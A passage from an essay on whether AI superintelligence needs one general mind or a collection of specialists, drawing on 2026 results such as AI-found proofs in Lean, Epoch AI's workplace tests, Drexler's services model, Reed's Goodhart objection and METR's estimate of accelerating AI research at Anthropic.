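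A single mutation can stop a drug from binding, which is one way tumours become resistant to treatment. A model that does not account for the lining of the pocket will fail to predict this. Masters and colleagues recommend building more physical and chemical knowledge into the models. If they are right that this is necessary, more examples of natural proteins will not be enough.

### Mathematical proofs in 2026

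AI systems achieved their most impressive results of 2026 in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

It would be useful to know whether Claude reached the proof by applying a method from one branch of mathematics to another. Gick and Holyoak's experiments suggest that people find this hard because they often fail to notice that something they know is relevant. In Alpöge's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By this account, Alpöge had a large part in choosing the direction,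 and Claude did best once it was set. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence that Claude can find a useful idea from a distant field unprompted.

A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean a day later. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had already worked out that the first conjecture implies the second, so the models did not need far transfer to connect waves with needles and only had to prove the stronger statement.

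A proof also records the finished argument, not the search that led to it. Even if it uses tools from two fields, its prover may have known from earlier papers that the tools work together. The lengths of the proofs do suggest, though, that a system can establish a result well before anyone has a compact explanation of it. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines, and according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a version posted five days later had 76,000. Line counts depend on how much a proof takes from existing libraries and how much detail it spells out, but this one fell by a factor of more than 200.

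Lean also makes gaps in understanding matter much less. If a model misjudges nine approaches out of ten, the checker rejects the failed proofs and the tenth still counts. KataGo had no such protection, so misjudging a single ring lost it the game. A system can therefore succeed in mathematics despite misunderstanding a good deal along the way, and we should expect AI to look strongest in fields where something else catches its mistakes.

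### Epoch AI's test of ordinary work

Most work can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In the October round, six leading models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research, and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

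In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it, and the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. The models did best at clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 was given many of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

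When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The index combines results from many benchmarks, so a model can lead it and still fall short on work that benchmarks do not cover.

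Performance is uneven even on benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the math version of the index when it came out, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Epoch's standard is demanding because the models had no chance to revise, and a new employee might also need a correction or two before a chart matched the house style. But the standard is only what Epoch expects of its own staff, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to greatly exceed the best people. Even if a system can prove results about prime numbers, it is some way from meeting that definition if it cannot yet plan a sound pilot study at Epoch.

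The business professor Ethan Mollick reaches a similar view from using Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) sets the bar at matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judges that the model almost meets it but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that these weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

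### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should have expected this. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works like ours, and "strange" to the extent that it does not. AI has a different structure from a brain, did not evolve, and got its goals from its makers. When it reaches the same results as people, it probably uses different methods, which will fail in different places. Similarly, birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, so they don't all struggle in the same weather.

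They argue that an absurd mistake therefore does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. People make absurd mistakes too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and a being immune to them might find our errors ridiculous, but nobody treats those errors as proof that people are unintelligent. Their point about IQ tests follows the same reasoning, since one good result is no better a guide to general ability than one bad result.

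Others draw a harsher conclusion from the same kind of evidence. Much of the argument has been about image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. A change too small for people to notice can make such a program confidently mislabel a picture. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2015 that these programs "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that looks real only from the usual road. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that people who credit these systems with concepts are reading too much into their successes.

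Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply by citing a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to real image features that people cannot see. The programs therefore do have a method, though an alien one.

This reply works well for pictures but less well for Go. In an altered picture, the program may have detected something real that people missed. But nothing in a Go position could make a doomed ring safe, so KataGo is wrong by the rules of the game. The comparison with optical illusions doesn't fit well either. Someone who knows the illusion may still see two equal lines as unequal, but can measure them with a ruler. KataGo kept losing rings even after a lot of practice with them. One could answer that nobody can simply tell KataGo to watch out for rings, as one would tell a novice, so perhaps it lacks a way to use advice more than it lacks the concept.

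The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly deny that odd errors show a lack of *general* intelligence, which depends on how many goals a system can reach in how many settings. The critics say that odd errors show a missing concept, which is sometimes true. The test is whether one idea would eliminate many separate errors. KataGo's losses do suggest a missing concept, because a correct idea about rings would have prevented nearly all of them. So do the protein models' errors, which all come from giving too little weight to what the molecule touches. GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment is only one case, and hardly a strange one, since human scientists have also mistaken a fault in their equipment for a discovery.

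Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from brains. This does not follow from the difference in structure alone. Different structures produce different strengths and weaknesses, but an AI system could still outperform the best person even at what it does worst. Whether AI will reach that point depends on how quickly its weakest abilities improve.

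### Which gaps close with more training

Some weak spots have improved very quickly. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Mantell and Stewart also report rapid progress on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Within six months, leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty.

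The models' training data included a lot about Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. The table compares the two games at their hardest difficulty.

| Player | Slay the Spire | Slay the Spire 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | 95% |

The hardest setting is easier in the sequel, so Astra's higher score doesn't mean it played better. But Astra knew much less about the sequel and still did reasonably well, so its skill can't all have come from reading. It was still far behind the best human players, even though AI systems were settling famous conjectures around the same time.

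It is hard to tell whether models could learn to overcome a weakness that nobody has yet trained them to fix. Their weakness at open-ended work has lasted through two rounds of Epoch's test, but those rounds were only weeks apart. Judgement may be slow to improve because it is hard to score automatically, and developers can give models far more practice at work that a program can mark. In that case, the weakness would come from too little practice rather than an inability to learn.

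The weakness in Go is better evidence of a persistent gap, because it remained after people tried three different ways to fix it. Training removed each known form of the error but left similar forms in place. This pattern suggests that a system has learned individual cases without the abstraction that connects them. Researchers can look for it in other domains by training a system on some variations of a problem and testing it on the rest. Goudarzi and colleagues' models passed this kind of test when they used a method learned in one area of mathematics to solve problems in another.

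Such tests work only on gaps that someone has already found. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring before a program trained to beat KataGo found it.

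## Arguments over one general mind versus a collection of specialists

KataGo lost at Go, its own domain. The case for a single general mind usually starts from another way a narrow system can lose, which is that its opponent acts outside its domain. The case for specialists starts from the observation that organisations outdo any individual by dividing work. Both sides are arguing about systems that don't exist yet, so it helps to test their claims on one example.

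Suppose a new virus appears that nobody has planned for. Stopping it will take biology to find out how it spreads and what protects people, logistics to deliver a vaccine, and persuasion to get people to accept it. Many people catch the virus when they wash a dead relative before burial, but nobody knows this yet. There is also a rumour that the vaccine causes infertility.

### The tiger and the poisoned meat

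Yudkowsky imagines a person facing a tiger. If the person runs, the tiger follows, and if the person climbs a tree, it waits underneath. But if the person comes back with an armoured tank or a piece of poisoned meat, the tiger can do nothing, because it cannot learn about such things. Yudkowsky concludes that a very small push from outside a narrow opponent's domain is enough to beat it. He adds that the person needs time to prepare, since someone thrown into a pit with the tiger, naked and without warning, will probably lose.

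A rumour that makes people refuse a vaccine takes little effort to start, and improving the vaccine does not stop it. A system that could only design vaccines would keep improving one that people refuse to take.

This is a good argument against relying on one specialist, but a weaker one against a collection. If the tiger could consult a specialist in poisons, it would leave the meat alone, provided it thought to ask. To beat a collection, an opponent has to find something that no member covers, or that no member would think to pass on to the right specialist. That gets harder as the collection grows. A general mind can have gaps too, so to have an advantage it would have to notice and fill them faster.

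### General intelligence as a threshold

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that a system either has general intelligence or does not. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough time and memory. A computer that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't run every program, however fast it is.

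Ruthenis thinks a general mind needs to be able to represent anything, including things built out of its earlier ideas. A chess player groups a series of moves into a strategy, and an economist groups many traders into a market. Strategies and markets follow different rules from the moves and traders that make them up, so a mind that keeps building upwards has to cope with rules of any kind. It also needs a way of planning that can use a new idea without practice. Suppose you forgot everything about tic-tac-toe, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily, because you could work out from the rules alone that the centre square is a good one.

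In the epidemic, a system with this ability could form the idea that burials spread the infection and immediately add gloves, trained burial teams and talks with the clergy to its plan. A system without it might treat the outbreak as the most similar disease it knew, perhaps influenza, and keep closing schools.

Critics of this view think general ability comes in degrees. Turing-completeness is a very low bar that ordinary computers passed decades ago, and adding planning methods to them did not produce a sudden leap. The large gap between people and other apes may come from language and culture, which let people build up ideas over many generations. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts there will be no single moment when AI becomes general. It describes models whose knowledge ranges from middle-school to graduate level, depending on the subject and how far it is from their training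 data.

Ruthenis answers that a general component could be present but weak, with older habits still controlling most of what the system does. The system's scores would then rise smoothly even though it had crossed the threshold. This may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test from outside.

A reader of Ruthenis suggested thinking of general intelligence as the sum of a geometric series, which goes some way towards reconciling the two views. Suppose each new abstraction leads, on average, to *r* more. A chain that starts with one abstraction will then contain this many in total:

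total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when *r* is 0.8, and 10 when *r* is 0.9, and it has no limit when *r* reaches 1. A steady improvement in *r* would therefore look unimpressive for a long time and then suddenly matter enormously, so there would be a threshold even though the ability comes in degrees.

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit this picture fairly well, since they rose very fast during 2026 but not in a single jump. The evidence fits another of Ruthenis's claims less well, that no system could do creative work in mathematics without also having the machinery for everything else. Models have now proved famous conjectures but failed to do ordinary jobs at Epoch AI to the standard expected of staff. Ruthenis could reply that the original argument used the example of inventing a new field, which is different from proving an old conjecture.

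### Jobs with few examples to learn from

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more practical argument for generality in 2020. Developers can train a system directly on a task if they have plenty of examples or can simulate it, as they do with games. Neither is possible for a chief executive's job, because there have been far too few chief executives to supply the data, and nobody can simulate in enough detail the company, staff, industry and wider world that each decision depends on. Ngo allowed that direct training might eventually work with a huge effort, but he expected AI to do such jobs sooner by generalising from what it had learned elsewhere, much as people run companies with brains that evolved for a very different life.

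Epidemics are an even clearer case, since only a few large ones occur in a century. Researchers can simulate millions of outbreaks, but the simulations contain only the routes of infection that the researchers thought of. If they didn't think of burials, a system could train on every simulated outbreak without learning to check whether burials were spreading the disease.

There is plenty of data for much of the work, though. Biologists have studied thousands of viruses, delivery companies move goods every day, and elections and advertising campaigns provide many examples of persuasion. Few examples exist of putting all of this together in an emergency. Ngo's argument therefore shows that whoever coordinates the response must be able to generalise broadly, but not that the coordinator must also design the vaccine.

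### Whether there is a higher kind of understanding

The physicist David Deutsch also believes that general intelligence arrives in one jump. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity* on this. Deutsch guesses that every true AI would be "a general-purpose explainer", as people are, and that a program doesn't get closer to this by imitating people more convincingly. He assumes this tentatively because he knows of no good argument that the abilities involved can come separately.

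Deutsch defines an explanation as a conjecture about how the world is that accounts for what people observe. Physics Today's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* adds that a good explanation is hard to alter without spoiling it and helps to predict many different phenomena. A good explanation is therefore a demanding kind of abstraction. The model that predicted orbits without Newton's law had no explanation of them in this sense.

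Deutsch concludes that machines could not have a higher kind of understanding than people, because he thinks people can already explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees's view amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. Ruthenis also thinks that people can in principle comprehend any system, but still expects machines to become far more capable than people.

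In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked how this fits with the differences among people. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where even finding the expiry date on a driving licence is difficult. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, except in cases such as brain damage, they could learn to understand it. He thinks their existing ideas and what they want to learn hold them back, just as an English speaker may never care enough about Mandarin to study it. Patel was not convinced, and pointed out that identical twins raised in different families still get very similar IQ scores.

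Computing something is also different from understanding it. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* observes that a child in kindergarten could learn to carry out each step of an advanced calculation on paper without knowing what it was for. If anything understood the result, it would be the child and the paper together. Another participant argues that a large enough shortage of memory is a difference in kind, because some theories will never fit into a human head. Deutsch could answer that the child will grow up and that people will one day be able to extend their memories. But this defends a claim about what people could become, and is little help in comparing today's people with a superintelligence.

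Even if Deutsch is right, a machine could easily be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which measures performance. Suppose cases of the virus double every week, and people would take ten weeks longer than a machine to discover that washing the dead is dangerous. Both would reach the same explanation, but the machine would reach it when the outbreak was about a thousandth of the size, since ten doublings multiply the number of cases by 1,024.

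### Services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the best-known case for a collection of specialists. He describes AI as a growing set of services, such as translating, designing aircraft or proving theorems. In his view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and that can be a service too. If some services can build others, the whole set can eventually do anything a single mind could, even though no single service can do everything. This depends on AI taking over most AI research.

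Drexler points out that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can all train at the same time because what each learns has little to do with what the others learn. Managing the company overlaps only slightly with any of their jobs, so he sees little to gain from having one mind do all of it.

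Drexler explains how a task would find the right service by describing a map on which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a tile. If a task lands in a gap, a slower process trains a new service to cover it, backed by an even slower process that researches new kinds of AI. The map could be literal, since many AI systems already represent words, pictures or products as lists of numbers and treat two things as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. One common measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

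Here is how this might go in the epidemic, using only three numbers, for how much each task or service involves biology, logistics and persuasion. (Real systems use anything from tens to thousands.)

| | Biology | Logistics | Persuasion | Similarity to the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the epidemic | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Vaccine design service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Delivery service | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
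| Disaster relief service | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

The best match is the disaster relief service, which doesn't cover biology. Simple matching isn't enough, so something has to split the task into parts before looking for services. Drexler expects high-level services to do this by delegating to narrower ones. Splitting this task would be fairly easy because its three parts are obvious, but it is much harder to see that burial customs belong with the biology.

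A collection also needs time to fill gaps. If building a service for the new virus takes four weeks, the outbreak will be 16 times larger when it is ready. A sensible shortcut is to adjust a service for a similar virus. Drexler recommends this kind of reuse, and says that using a service in a new context is itself a form of transfer learning. He also expects some services to know a great deal outside their job. A good translator, for example, benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology. The breadth of his collection therefore depends partly on transfer. He mainly rejects the idea that broad ability has to belong to a single agent with its own goals.

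### What limited resources favour

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists because resources are limited. Energy, memory and training time spent on one task are not available for another, so they think an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is very unlikely to match the best specialist at either. Learning several tasks together can even make a system worse at them if the tasks require conflicting changes to its internal settings, which researchers call negative transfer. They see the same trade-off in nature, where an organism with traits for many environments rarely has the ideal combination for any of them. They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, but those have little bearing on a world with regularities.

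How much this matters depends on the tasks. Training on one task can help with others that share its structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, and the small models trained in six domains at once did about as well in each as models trained in only one. More importantly, Goldfeder and colleagues compare a general system with the best possible specialist, while Bostrom compares it with the best person. A general system could lose to a specialised program in every domain and still beat every human in all of them. The efficiency argument gives good reason to expect specialists to be more efficient or better at their own jobs, but it doesn't rule out a general superintelligence.

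Whether a system counts as one mind or many may also depend partly on where one draws its boundary. Some large models contain many separate parts and send each piece of input to only a few of them. Drexler describes a translation system with thousands of small networks and a component that chose several of them for each fragment of a sentence. The networks all started with the same design but came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning during training. The result can be described as a single system or as a collection of specialists.

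In the epidemic, a specialist in vaccines would probably design a better vaccine than a generalist. The difficulty arises with problems that span domains. Suppose vaccine A needs two doses and a very cold freezer, while vaccine B needs one dose and an ordinary fridge.

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for people who take the full course | 95% | 70% |
| Share of the population that deliveries can reach | 60% | 95% |
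| Share of those people who take the full course | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the population with protection | 28.5% | 53.2% |

A biologist who looked only at the first row would choose A. But if each patient infects two others on average, the outbreak will shrink only once more than half the population is protected, so only B would end it.

A coordinator could work this out by multiplying three numbers, without knowing any biology. Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to design this sort of coordination deliberately. That should work well for choosing a vaccine, because somebody knew beforehand which three questions to ask, but nobody would have included a question about washing the dead.

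### Integrated and attached skill

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguished between skills that are integrated with the rest of an AI's abilities and skills that are only attached, a distinction that applies even within a single system. His example is an AI that is superhuman at writing very fast code for the chips that run AI models. If that skill were attached, like a separate tool, the part that writes the code would make little use of the AI's wider knowledge, and nothing it learned would help much elsewhere. Engineers could even move the skill into a small, weak model for people to use.

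The skill might instead be integrated, meaning that the AI would write fast code by combining general ability with clever strategies, some of which are useful in other fields. With very little practice, it could apply what it had learned to a completely different domain. A weak model could not have this skill, because much of it would consist of general ability.

Greenblatt thought the leading models of the time were much closer to having attached skills, especially where developers had trained them most heavily. He expected this to change as models improved, and to have changed substantially by the time AI can do virtually all human mental work. Even then, he thought AI might remain somewhat worse than people at integrating what it learns, and make up for it with speed, knowledge and the ability to train on far more examples.

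In the epidemic, how much the AI outperforms people depends on whether its skills are attached or integrated. If its skill at designing proteins is attached, it has a superb tool but plans the rest of the response with its ordinary judgement, and a health minister with the same tool might do nearly as well. If its skills are integrated, its plan could also be superhuman, and the minister could not match it just by using the tool.

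To test whether a skill is integrated or attached, researchers could take two identical copies of a model, make one superhuman at forecasting influenza, and then teach both to forecast how rumours spread. The influenza skill is largely integrated if the trained copy needs 20 examples to get good at the new task and the other needs 2,000, but attached if both need 2,000. A third copy should first learn to forecast something unrelated, such as the weather, in case the influenza copy has an advantage only because it is used to giving forecasts in the right format. This has been a problem in the experiments on training models in mathematics.

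Researchers could also try to move the influenza skill into a much smaller model. If the small model forecasts influenza just as well but is poor at everything else, the skill did not depend on general ability. An AI's ability to describe its own methods would be weaker evidence, since it might describe them correctly and still be unable to use them on a new problem.

Existing results give some support to both views. The models that learned a mathematical method from one topic and used it on another had integrated it to some extent, though the topics were close. The models that were trained in other domains and improved at mathematics, programming and science, but hardly at logic puzzles, look more like systems with attached skills.

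### Who does the combining

If a collection of specialists did stop the epidemic, that would not by itself show that any part of it had transferred ideas between domains. Facts from different fields can be combined without transfer. The vaccine calculation uses facts from three fields, but nothing from one field improves anyone's understanding of another.

The rumour, by contrast, spreads from person to person, so the arithmetic of the virus also applies to it. If each believer convinces r other people on average, and r is less than 1, the rumour will die out after 1/(1 − r) people have believed it for each person who started it. Biologists know that protecting the people with the most contacts first helps against a virus. Someone who saw the likeness could try the same with the rumour, by talking to midwives and shopkeepers before it reached them. This is far transfer, and it depends on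 an abstraction that leaves out whether the thing spreading is a virus or a story. The abstraction can also mislead, because a single contact may be enough to infect someone, while many people will believe a rumour only after hearing it from several others.

In a collection, the idea could come from whatever assigns the work, which engineers often call a router. A router that follows a fixed list of rules would send the virus to the biologist and the rumour to the persuader, and neither would receive information about the other's problem, so nothing would transfer between them. The collection would do well only on tasks that divide up the way the people who wrote the rules expected.

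If people combine the specialists' work, they are the ones doing the transfer. Drexler gives people a large part in guiding AI services, which may be safe and sensible. But the collection's ability in unfamiliar situations would then depend heavily on people and be subject to their limits. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to connect the fortress with the tumour until someone gave them a hint, and a committee of officials with a hundred superhuman services might also overlook the burials. It would be hard to call such a collection superintelligent at tasks that require transfer, because people would be its weakest part there.

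A router could instead learn what different tasks have in common. It would then be forming abstractions across domains, which is much of what people mean by a general mind, though it could leave the details of virology to specialists. Drexler's point about managers suggests that it might not need to know much. To find the burials, it could ask the biologist what kinds of contact spread the virus, and then ask a specialist in local customs when people have that kind of contact. It would rely mainly on the idea of contact, which both specialists would have to understand in the same way.

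Researchers could measure how much depends on the coordinator by having a fixed set of rules, a team of people and a general AI model each coordinate the same specialists in simulated outbreaks. Some outbreaks should contain a surprise that the people who wrote the rules did not know about. If the fixed rules did as well as the general model on all the outbreaks, good specialists would be enough. If the rules matched it only on outbreaks without a surprise, the general model must have supplied something the specialists lacked.

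## Whether skill at AI research alone could lead to superintelligence

Drexler's collection of AI services gains the abilities it lacks because some of its services build others. A single narrow system might therefore be enough to start with, if it were superb at AI research. It would not need to understand viruses, law or diplomacy, because it could design systems that learn those subjects.

This is a version of Good's argument about machines that design better machines. According to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers think researchers' use of AI is the start of the "intelligence explosion" Good predicted, while others think AI is only a useful tool in research that people direct. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a chance of over 60 percent that by the end of 2028 an AI system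 will be able to build its own successor without human help.

### The argument and its hidden premise

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system becomes better than people at AI research, but not at much else.
2. It designs a system that is better still at AI research, and the process repeats.
3. After enough rounds, the newest systems can learn almost any domain far better than people can.
4. They learn those domains, and the result is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

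The first system does not have to transfer anything from AI research to law, because designers can lack the abilities of the systems they design. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not have beaten Kasparov at chess. The final system would still need whatever abilities broad competence requires, so the argument is about how a superintelligence might arise, not how it would work inside.

Deep Blue's programmers could tell whether a change had helped, because a chess program wins or loses. Step 3 assumes that automated researchers could also tell when they had improved a system's ability to negotiate a ceasefire or comfort a frightened patient. If they can't measure such skills, the argument depends on the unstated premise that methods chosen for their success on measurable tasks, such as programming, also work for those skills.

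The premise has some support. Goldblum and colleagues found that a network design meant for images also worked for predicting airline delays. But they could check the predictions against the actual delays, and a ceasefire negotiator has nothing similar to check against.

The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a lab tries many training methods and keeps the one with the highest test score, where each score is the sum of real skill and quirks of the test. If skill and quirks are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, half of the winner's lead comes from skill on average. If the quirks vary three times as widely as skill, only a tenth does.

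Real skill rises in both cases, so a poor test of this kind slows progress without stopping it. Progress stops only if the lab starts finding changes that raise the score without adding skill. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that training always misses the intended objective to some degree, because models are imperfect approximations, data are limited and the training process does not find the best solution. Their argument doesn't imply that training misses the objective by a large amount.

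### Reed's objection

In his May 2026 essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence in all domains. In his view, an isolated system that improved itself against tests would seem to be approaching superintelligence, but its gains would not carry over outside the lab.

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, says each one takes an engineer about a week to build and fixes a single observed failure. Reed thinks developers would not need to work this way if their models generalised well.

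Reed continues that AI companies don't have the data their systems would need to practice most jobs. The internet is full of advice about running a company or winning an election, but has few records of the steps involved. Programming is an exception because the code people post online is the work itself. Reed compares training on advice for other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help, because even a system that learns a thousand times as much from each example needs examples to learn from.

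Reed gives two reasons to doubt that the automated researchers could simulate the missing practice. First, they could not tell whether a simulated success was a real one in a task they did not yet understand. Even in programming, according to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known test. Second, Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that no simulator can contain what millions of customers will choose, because that information isn't recorded anywhere until they choose.

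Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. Reed spends weeks planning a strategy before each game, and the other players make it useless by about the fifth minute.

A superintelligence might not need to know everything in advance if it could learn very quickly once deployed. Reed replies that researchers could not develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

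Reed argues that superintelligence will depend on companies putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive, but does not claim it is impossible. AI companies might take over one industry after another to get the data, or build factories and record the workers. Reed also allows that these companies already get useful data from their own programming and from some of their legal and marketing work.

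### How well the objection holds up

The claim about missing data is too strong. Commentary on chess contains the rules and a good deal of strategy, so a program that had read it would need fewer games to learn from. People also take up jobs without having seen a step-by-step record of how to do them. They rely on general knowledge and an ability to learn on the job, which is why Ngo expected AI to become able to do a chief executive's work by generalising.

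Reed's answer about fast learners has also weakened since May. ARC Prize's unfamiliar games give labs a varied set of problems for testing a learner, and by September GPT-6 Astra could finish nearly all the levels in fewer actions than a typical person. But success in games with fixed rules and clear goals is weak evidence that a system can learn from customers, who change their minds and may take a year to show whether they are satisfied.

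One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether generalisation improves smoothly with more data. Models sometimes show a sudden rise in their ability to generalise during training, an effect called grokking. If broad ability appears this way, slow progress one skill at a time doesn't predict later progress well, though the reader admitted that nobody knows where the threshold is. The same reader expected companies to start with industries where AI is easy to introduce and to train models on managers' feedback. The reader thus accepted Reed's view that systems need real work to learn from, but not that getting it will take long.

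Benjamin Todd, who writes about the effects of AI, replies more directly in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November. In another test, models and experts each score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

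These trends count against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. They are weaker evidence for the hidden premise, because developers and their customers have also worked directly on legal AI. Todd reports that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. Reed would expect progress in a field where companies deploy AI this heavily.

Todd has another argument that avoids this problem. Finding a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a checkable task, so automated researchers might do it within as little as a year, and the new algorithm would help everywhere. This argument again relies on the hidden premise, here that an algorithm that learns efficiently on checkable tasks also does so on other tasks. That premise seems more plausible for a learning algorithm than for a particular skill, but a learner still needs some sign of whether it has succeeded.

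### How fast AI research is accelerating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

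METR based the public estimate on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of general capability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

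METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion about causes. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold with its July models.

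The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed at first, and its case that AI now sustains the faster pace depends largely on the redacted evidence.

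If METR is right, AI must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from both computing power and better software. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four without extra computing power means that software must contribute three. Software ideas in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally:

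rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate of AI progress with the same computing power requires a ninefold increase in labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Under a simple extrapolation, self-reinforcing acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year.

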